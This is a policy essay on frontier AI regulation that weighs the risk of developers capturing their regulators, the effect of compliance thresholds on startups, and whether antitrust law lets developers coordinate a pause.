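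Amodei gives two general reasons for caution about early rules, and uses them to explain why Anthropic was wary of detailed laws in 2023 and 2024. One, which he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs. The other is the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. But the dilemma is also a reason not to wait, because by the time the dangers are clear, the companies may be rich enough to block any law they dislike. It is a stronger argument for getting information from developers early than for delaying legislation.

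Regulators can also learn from people other than developers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to US federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study counts citations, so it can't show whose evidence was most useful. For example, a developer that described its own unpublished tests would cite little, but might give an agency more useful information than a commenter who cited many sources.

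### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered Amodei's September essay five days after it appeared. Karpf, who studies political communication, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise it whenever it gets in the company's way. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf thought that Amodei's worries had come to matter less than those ambitions.

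Karpf also says, less fairly, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer, and in November he asked for a government power to block training. Karpf has a stronger argument when he objects to the industry shaping the system that will regulate it, even if its leaders have good intentions. Timothy Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

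Removing the conflict of interest would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a developer had no financial stake and knew that a new model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and would bring forward a cancer treatment by two years. It would be the best source for both figures, but it would have no special authority to decide whether getting the treatment earlier was worth the risk. Similarly, an engineer can tell a town how likely a dam is to fail, but the residents should decide, through a government they can vote out, whether to live below it.

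This suggests that developers should supply facts and leave the choices to legislators, but facts and choices are hard to separate. A computing threshold seems technical, but it determines which companies must obey the law. The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft bill would have determined how long the government had to wait before acting. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, whose study of capture appears below, that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds". The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military will always know better.

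### How an industry can capture its regulator

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known account of industry's influence on regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Companies want these favours, and in return they can offer politicians the votes and campaign money they need.

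The public usually loses this exchange because each person loses only a little. Suppose a rule that keeps out new firms costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and gives four established companies $125 million each. No customer will spend a week fighting over $5, but each company could spend $50 million on lobbying in the first year and still profit.

American airlines were one of Stigler's examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and in 40 years it never approved a new major ("trunk") carrier, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). Altman's 2023 proposal for an agency to license powerful AI could have led to something similar, although he has since abandoned it.

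*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture by industry because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise how little they know turn to experts, but those experts come from dominant companies with their own interests.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses less concern about the industry. It observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that large ones have more often exploited existing rules. It warns that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, might press a central regulator to protect their jobs. Stigler's reasoning applies to these groups too, since a well-organised profession can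 also want favours from the state.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why captured rules often sound virtuous. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol for moral reasons. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers profited without having to conspire with the Baptists or even meet them.

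The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the chief executives of AI companies as the bootleggers. He has a financial interest too, because his firm invests in startups. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance, in which researchers who sincerely believe in open science make a persuasive public case that helps investors who would profit from having no rules. Yandle's theory helps explain how a rule gets passed, but it can't settle whether the rule is good, since a Sunday ban might reduce drunkenness even if it makes bootleggers rich.

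### What would prove capture?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as the repeated or consistent steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. An accuser therefore has to show that the industry meant to bend the rule, that its efforts changed the outcome, and that the public lost as a result. Showing that a company benefits from the rule isn't enough, because an accusation that could be made against anyone who benefits would mean very little.

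The main episodes in AI policy look like this by that standard:

| Episode | Self-interested intent | Influence on the outcome | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters from OpenAI, Google and Meta against SB 1047, 2024 | Likely | Uncertain | Disputed |
| Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047, 2024 | Possible, since they reduced its own exposure | Clear, since Wiener accepted many of them | None that lasted, since Newsom vetoed the bill |
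| Lobbying for the ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Likely | Slight, since the Senate removed the ban | None |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, 2026 | Disputed | None so far | None so far |

The letters against SB 1047 come closest to meeting the whole standard, but their influence is hard to establish. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. Technology companies had long made that argument in Europe. Newsom may have taken it from them, or he may have independently found it convincing.

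Carpenter and Moss's standard works well for historians but is hard for legislators to meet, because it requires an agreed idea of the public interest and proof that the public has lost out, which may come only after a disaster. A legislature can reasonably guard against capture before anyone has proved it, just as companies have different people approve and make payments without accusing anyone of theft.

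### What 17 interviews found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how the industry was influencing American rules. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, people at American think tanks and advocacy groups, and a few Europeans. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can exert influence and asked which mattered most in AI.

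| Channel | Interviews | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, for instance by warning of a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones |
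| Status | 7 | The prestige of executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing policymakers through the press |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that industry would win weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One thought that legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars, because the price already kept most competitors out. A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing to comply while its competitors have to catch up.

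Several experts were uneasy about the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House and about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because such promises can set the agenda for later laws. Amodei considers this influence one of the benefits of leading by example. Whether it helps or harms depends on how good the promises are and on whether legislators treat them as a starting point or as the most they can ask for.

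The counts show what a small group of outsiders believed; they don't measure influence. People who worked for developers might have described the same meetings differently. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047 and before the AI industry had super PACs. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important, which would be surprising after the 2026 elections.

In a later study, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, researchers looked for signs of capture in news articles about major AI events. They identified 27 patterns and compared them with the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The findings support the interviewees' impression that companies use many channels, but they don't show that the companies' methods worked.

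Companies can overwhelm a regulator with technical material that only they have the staff to produce, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called information capture. Tran and colleagues tested for this directly in public comments on AI and found little sign of it, since businesses did not submit more technical evidence than others. Such overload came up in only one of Wei's 17 interviews. Neither finding is much evidence about private meetings, where a company can make claims that nobody else has the chance to answer.

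### Do the costs of regulation favour the giants?

Sacks made the most specific accusation of capture on 30 November 2026, after Amodei's second essay. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that the proposed rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Fixed costs stay the same however large a company is. He also thought the rules would not work at all for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

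Suppose a law requires tests and reports that cost every developer $10 million a year, and compare a law that covers everyone with one that covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue:

| Company's revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

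Sacks is right about how fixed costs work. Without a threshold, the duty is a thousand times more burdensome for the smallest company than for the largest, and it could put the smallest out of business while barely affecting the largest.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, shows that regulation can favor large firms. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and their outside technology vendors. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. But the law had no general exemption for small firms, so it is better evidence about AI laws that cover small developers than about those that exempt them.

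The threshold solves most of the problem but creates a smaller one for companies just below it. Crossing it would cost such a company $10 million a year, even if its revenue grew by only $1 million. The company might limit its growth or sell itself to a much larger one that already complies. Legislators could avoid this by phasing in the duties as revenue grows. For example, if compliance cost 2 percent of revenue above $500 million, a company would not face the full $10 million until its revenue reached $1 billion.

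Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge in August. He wrote that it is too simple to see regulation either as protecting incumbents, as people in Silicon Valley tend to, or as restraining corporate power, as people outside it tend to. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. A copy of his post in the newsletter The Code gives as examples SB 53's revenue threshold and Anthropic's preference for stricter tests on frontier models than on models behind the frontier.

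Amodei overstates when he says SB 53 exempts smaller companies "completely", because some of its reporting duties apply to frontier developers of any size. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) says some startups doubt that size thresholds spare them. For example, they might pay more for a large developer's model if the developer passes on the cost of complying.

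The choice of threshold strongly affects how much a rule burdens smaller firms. Sacks complained in October that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover much smaller startups because it treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A rough calculation supports him. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. A run of 10²⁷ operations would cost about $1.4 billion. The $10 million duty would add 70 percent to the cost of the smaller run and less than 1 percent to that of the larger one.

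Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also says that many thresholds fail to spare small companies, and prefers to base them on revenue. On this point, it and Anthropic are closer than their election spending would suggest. But revenue alone would miss a startup that had raised billions of dollars and trained a dangerous model before selling anything. Anthropic (2026) addresses this in its Advanced AI Framework by first considering whether a model is capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, then using both revenue and spending to identify the very large developers.

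Some of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. His proposed waiting period falls hardest on the company with the best model, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. Stigler would expect an incumbent to request nearly the opposite. Self-interest more easily explains the proposal for compulsory evaluators. Anthropic already has them, so a law requiring them would cost it little and its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes this strategy. But if those rivals are Google and Meta, they can afford the evaluations, and the public loses nothing by making them pay for what a competitor already accepts.

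### The special case of open-weight models

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download, change and run them. These open-weight models compete with the paid services of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A law that open-weight developers could not obey would remove some of that competition.

In July 2026, David Sacks accused Anthropic of not wanting competition. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he objected to treating Chinese open-weight models as tainted by intellectual property theft. He said that American companies build on these models, and gave Thinking Machines and Cursor as examples. Both had started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. Once a model's weights are public, a company can run it on its own computers without sending anything to China.

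He has a point about that proposal. Whether a developer copied from a competitor has little to do with how dangerous its model is, so a rule against copied models would protect Anthropic's business more obviously than it would protect the public.

Testing a powerful model before anyone publishes its weights is easier to justify. Once the weights are public, the company can't add a filter or withdraw the model when something goes wrong, as it could if it only sold access, and users can remove the safeguards it trained in. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models for this reason. Exempting every small or open model would therefore leave a real gap in the rules, and developers have lobbied for such exemptions too. One of Wei's interviewees described industry attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act.

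Legislators could apply the same capability test to open and closed models and have a public body pay to test the open ones. Small developers would then avoid the fixed cost that Sacks objects to, and would have to keep their weights private only if their models failed.

### When the industry wins weak rules

The airlines Stigler described wanted more regulation, but an industry can also use its influence to get less regulation than the public needs, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. This kind of capture naturally attracts more supporters, because a barrier to new competitors helps only the companies already in the market, while weak rules save money for every developer and for their investors and chip suppliers. Far more companies backed the 2025 campaigns against state AI laws than have ever called for licensing.

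Anthropic's draft bill drew both kinds of accusation within a few days. Sacks said it would burden startups. Hashim thought it was too weak to stop a dangerous model and, because it came when politicians were unusually willing to act, might prevent stronger regulation later. They could both be right, since a law can require paperwork from hundreds of small companies and still give the government no practical way to stop a dangerous model from one of the four largest.

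The draft's rules on paying evaluators are a weaker safeguard than they appear. AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would ban a bonus for a good report, but every evaluator would know that the company could still hire a friendlier evaluator the following year.

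OpenAI published a proposal for governing frontier AI eight days before Anthropic's June framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal set out the preemption of state laws in detail but was vague about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessments. It left much of that work to policymakers. If Congress passed such a proposal as written, state laws could disappear long before the federal system meant to replace them could function.

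Hashim's criticism also bears on the leverage argument. If Anthropic uses its influence in Washington to propose weaker rules than legislators had already drafted, the public would be better off if the company stayed out. But its support for SB 53 and its opposition to the ten-year ban suggest that its involvement can also help, so the answer depends on the bill.

### What could keep developers honest

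A government that has its own experts can use what developers tell it without having to trust them. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, but money is the obvious obstacle. Karpf says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommended for the EU's AI Office would cost $64 million a year, or about 0.13 percent of the revenue of a single company with $50 billion in revenue.

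A compulsory levy on large developers could cover this, as New York plans for its new office. The companies would pay but have no say in whom the office hired or what it investigated. This would be much safer than letting them sponsor government posts directly. One of Wei's interviewees said that companies already help to fund or fill some government roles.

Good salaries would also slow the revolving door, through which officials leave to work for the companies they regulated. An interviewee expected that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be in great demand. A waiting period before officials can join a developer would help too, but good engineers may refuse to work for the government if it is too long.

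Disclosure is easier, and the leaked Anthropic draft illustrates its effect. Stanciuc reports that safety advocates were furious when the text came out, and that within four days Anthropic had promised to revise it. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company known for promoting safety that suddenly had to defend itself. If Congress required companies to publish any bill text they gave to legislators, critics would not need a leak. Companies might respond by making their suggestions in conversation, so legislators should record those meetings as well.

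The public comment process is already transparent, but a company that fails to persuade regulators there can try other channels. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups to reject them. A regulator can evidently consider an industry's views without adopting them, at least when it has to give its reasons in writing.

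Independent evaluators are the safeguard developers prefer, but Karpf doubts they will stay independent. Bank supervisors can work inside a bank because the law puts them there and the bank can be punished under it. Evaluators invited by a company lack that protection. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there, and if the company matches those salaries, they will depend on it for their income. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron.

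METR's first months at Anthropic are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this worry, because its evaluators publicly questioned whether the company had accurately described its research speedup. But Anthropic invited them and could decline to renew the arrangement, so Karpf's longer-term concern still stands.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much it matters how auditors are paid. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just under the legal limit even when pollution exceeded it. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were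 about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

California's AB 1 would take the first of those steps by having the state assign evaluators to large developers. Amodei wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators together and ensure that evaluators have funding and access. The Gujarat results suggest that industry should have no part in choosing or paying them. However, random assignment would achieve little at first, because so few organisations can evaluate a frontier model that the same ones would be assigned repeatedly.

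Even a fair law will need correcting as the technology changes. Frazier favours sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. These would remove outdated rules, but they would also give the industry a second chance to defeat good ones, since it would only have to block the renewal. A compulsory review every two years, with the old rules in force until legislators replaced them, would provide most of the benefit without that risk.

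## Can competing developers legally agree to slow down?

A company that fears losing its lead by slowing down alone could ask its rivals to slow down too. But competition law strongly discourages agreements among rivals to sell less or to improve their products more slowly, because customers usually pay more and get less. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) writes that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a joint pause even if the companies could verify it.

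### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But an agreement between competitors simply to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output is illegal *per se*, whatever their reasons for making it.

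An agreement to hold back new models looks like a limit on output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to arrangements they had little experience of, and the developers could make that argument. Even if a court accepted it, they could still lose the case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous, which is more or less what the developers believe about the AI race.

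Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year because their AI improved more slowly, their losses would total $600 million, and they could collect the full $1.8 billion award from any one of the companies.

In Europe, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. These include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", so the article covers a cap on research. An agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The last condition would be hard to meet if all the leading developers joined. Fines can reach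 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission did not object to the companies standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. AI developers could fairly argue that they would be holding back something dangerous rather than something protective, as the carmakers did. But slowing down together would also save each developer money and spare it from competition, so a regulator would want more than the companies' word about their motives.

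### Some cooperation is much safer than the rest

The legal risk depends mainly on whether each company remains free to decide what to build and when to sell it.

| What the developers do together | Legal risk in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety research | Low | It helps each of them make a better product |
| Agree on common safety tests | Low, if the process is fair | Each company still decides what to do about its results |
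| Tell each other their release dates | Substantial | It makes it easier to avoid competing |
| Agree to a waiting period before new models help with research | High | It slows every company's later products |
| Agree to cap training | Highest | It directly limits what they can develop and sell |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption, but they used only models that were already public. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may be the reason. If so, the fear would make such tests less useful for safety, since the best time to find a dangerous flaw is before release.

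Companies can also use common tests to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to vote at a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. The Supreme Court refused to shield the company that had been sued from antitrust liability. AI developers could write a test that their own models passed easily and open-weight models failed, so people with no stake in the results should help write common tests.

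A joint waiting period is easier to defend than a cap on training. Companies could still sell their new models during the wait, so customers would lose nothing at first. But customers would get later models more slowly, and a court could reasonably treat that delay as the purpose of the agreement.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company can slow down on its own, and its rivals can lawfully watch it and independently decide to do the same.

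Conditional commitments are riskier. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for inviting a competitor to collude, even if the competitor never accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. Valassis's chief executive had used an earnings call to tell the company's only rival how they could end a price war. The details that make an AI developer's promise credible, such as the names of its rivals and the exact length of the pause, would also make it look more like an invitation to collude.

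### Coordinated pausing, step by step

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a dangerous test result at one developer leads the others to pause as well. It has five steps:

1. **Test.** Developers or outside evaluators check models for dangerous capabilities. This raises little legal risk.
2. **Pause individually.** A developer whose model fails stops training it, pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research. It may do this on its own, but a promise to its rivals that it will do so could be an unlawful agreement.
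3. **Pause together.** The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models. Most of the legal risk is here, because one company's test result takes its competitors' products off the market.
4. **Investigate.** The developers study the capability and add safeguards. They could do much of this as ordinary joint research.
5. **Resume.** Work restarts once the models meet safety thresholds. If competitors decide together when that has happened, they control when each of them can sell.

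Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers promise nothing, but the public presses them to pause | Little |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to notify each other and pause | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause when one model fails | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
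| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation makes them pause | None from obeying it |

The agreements to slow down that would work best without a law are also the riskiest legally. A developer will trust a pause more if its rivals have made firm promises, must report failures, submit to inspection and face penalties if they cheat. Felstead observes that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

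The mutual auditor partly solves the legal problem, since an independent body that applies objective tests has less room to serve the companies' commercial interests. METR already has evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But if it told one company to stop because the other's model had failed, a court might see a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a go-between. METR could more safely publish the failure and let each company decide how to respond, but the companies might then carry on.

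### The fight over the waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between developers "or at least enable" them. He asked it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*), which would not require the government to join the talks. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

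The AI users' lawsuit over the alleged slowdown pact, *Buist v. Anthropic*, followed on 18 September. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies showed they knew they were coordinating when they asked for a waiver, and showed intent when they went ahead without one. The complaint contains no leaked documents or secret witnesses, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

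The public statements are weak evidence of a binding deal. When Musk wrote "Dario is right", he did not say which model he would delay or for how long. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behavior alone is not enough. Lehane's remark about weeks of private talks is more useful to the plaintiffs, because those talks could have produced something more definite.

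The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since *Noerr* (1961), even when competitors lobby for a law that would restrain trade. So the developers can campaign together for a law that makes them all slow down, as long as they don't coordinate a slowdown before it passes.

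*Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg refused to join the push for pacing, citing liability and competition. Staying out also suited Meta commercially, because it could catch up if its rivals slowed down.

Sacks rejected the waiver as permission to form a cartel. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That goes much further than a waiver for conversations, which makes the administration's suspicion easier to understand. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Republican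 senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want stricter regulation. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that the companies warn their products could be catastrophic, then ask for immunity from collusion law, a regulator of their own and the preemption of state laws. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Instead, they propose a structure that safety talks could use until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

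Structured talks would meet much of the need Amodei described. Trade associations routinely work from a written agenda, have antitrust lawyers in the room and ban discussion of prices or release dates. Under these rules, developers could compare failed safety tests, but they could not agree on how long to delay their next models, which is the part of pacing that matters most.

The developers have a good answer to the charge of a ruse. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination in 2024, two years before Amodei called for a slowdown, and was seeking a smaller favour than immunity. The *Buist* lawsuit came six days after his essay, so the legal danger was real, and even a company that expected to win might prefer to avoid years of litigation. Antitrust law also mainly addresses harm to customers and competition, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt people who had never bought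 anything from these companies as well.

These points support protecting talks about safety. They offer much weaker support for letting the companies choose the length and terms of a slowdown, because even sincere executives could set terms that suited their own release schedules.

### Lawful routes and what they cost

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over antitrust waivers suggests. But a company protected from federal prosecution may still be sued by its customers or by state attorneys general.

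The easiest route is a business review letter. Companies must disclose their plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. An answer may take months, although in 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about Covid-19 within seven days. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and the department can change its mind. This route would suit a common testing programme much better than a cap on training.

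Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted letters or other official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Commissioner Ferguson's dissent, and have since opened an inquiry into such collaboration. Restoring the old guidelines would not help much, because their safe harbour for joint research required at least three independent rival efforts to remain, and a pact among the four biggest developers would probably leave too few.

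The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers more protection. Courts must judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their venture owe only actual damages if they lose. In the example above, that would cut the award from $1.8 billion to $600 million. The act gives similar treatment to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them. It also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it could cover the investigation in Alaga and Schuett's scheme but not the joint pause. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the act to allow time-limited, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers.

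The Defense Production Act gives stronger protection. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors to deal with a threat to national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against government and private antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

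That agreement was meant to get more goods to hospitals, while an agreement to develop less AI would be a much less familiar use of the law. It would also need the president's support, and Trump has rejected calls for regulation. The companies would have to let the government oversee their talks and give the White House even more influence over them.

Talks convened by the government carry less legal risk, but they do not give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse them. The White House Accord, which commits its signers to regular meetings on safety standards, therefore does not protect them if they use a meeting to agree on a slowdown.

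Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can also let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Under a doctrine that began with *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a state can shield private companies from antitrust liability if it clearly authorises their conduct and actively supervises it. California, for example, would need officials who could examine a pact's terms and reject them. It could not just declare the pact lawful and leave the companies to run it. A federal preemption law might also override the arrangement.

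Congress could give developers the clearest protection from antitrust law. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed it in July 2026. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. A 2015 law already exempts companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. But an exemption for sharing information about threats would not allow companies to agree on a pause.

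A law that required developers to slow down would be better than an exemption. Companies that obey the same law have not conspired, and the law would bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary pact. California's SB 27, with its waiting period and cap on research, would work this way. But legislation is slow, and developers would have to accept terms that someone else wrote.

### Europe has no waiver to give

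An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, because Article 101 applies to agreements that restrict competition there, even if the companies made them in California. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Nobody had asked the European Commission for clearance when Amodei published his September essay.

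Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions of Article 101, and they risk a fine if they are wrong. The Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions, so the developers could ask how it would view a joint waiting period. A US law that made each developer wait would also largely avoid the Article 101 problem, because the developers would not have made an agreement.

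## How could a leading company bring about international rules?

A US law that slowed every American developer would not bind Chinese ones. The leverage argument therefore works only if a company can influence governments that it does not answer to and may not do business with. There are five main ways it might do this.

### From one company's lead to a common rule

A company can show that a limit is workable by following it and publishing the results. If a developer waited 60 days before using each new model in its own research, and reported how much revenue and progress it lost, legislators in any country could compare the industry's warnings with real figures. The demonstration fails if only a rich company could afford the limit, or if the limit is too mild to reveal much about a strict one. Anthropic's 14-day wait can show that a company is able to put such a rule into practice, but not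 that it could sustain a 90-day wait.

A company that already faces strict rules at home can press for its foreign rivals to face them too. The political scientist David Vogel described this in *Trading Up* (1995). Domestic producers who want equal terms join environmental or consumer groups who want stricter standards everywhere, and together they persuade their government to demand those standards of its trading partners. Foreign governments agree because their exporters want to keep selling in a large market. Vogel called this spread of stricter standards the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust.

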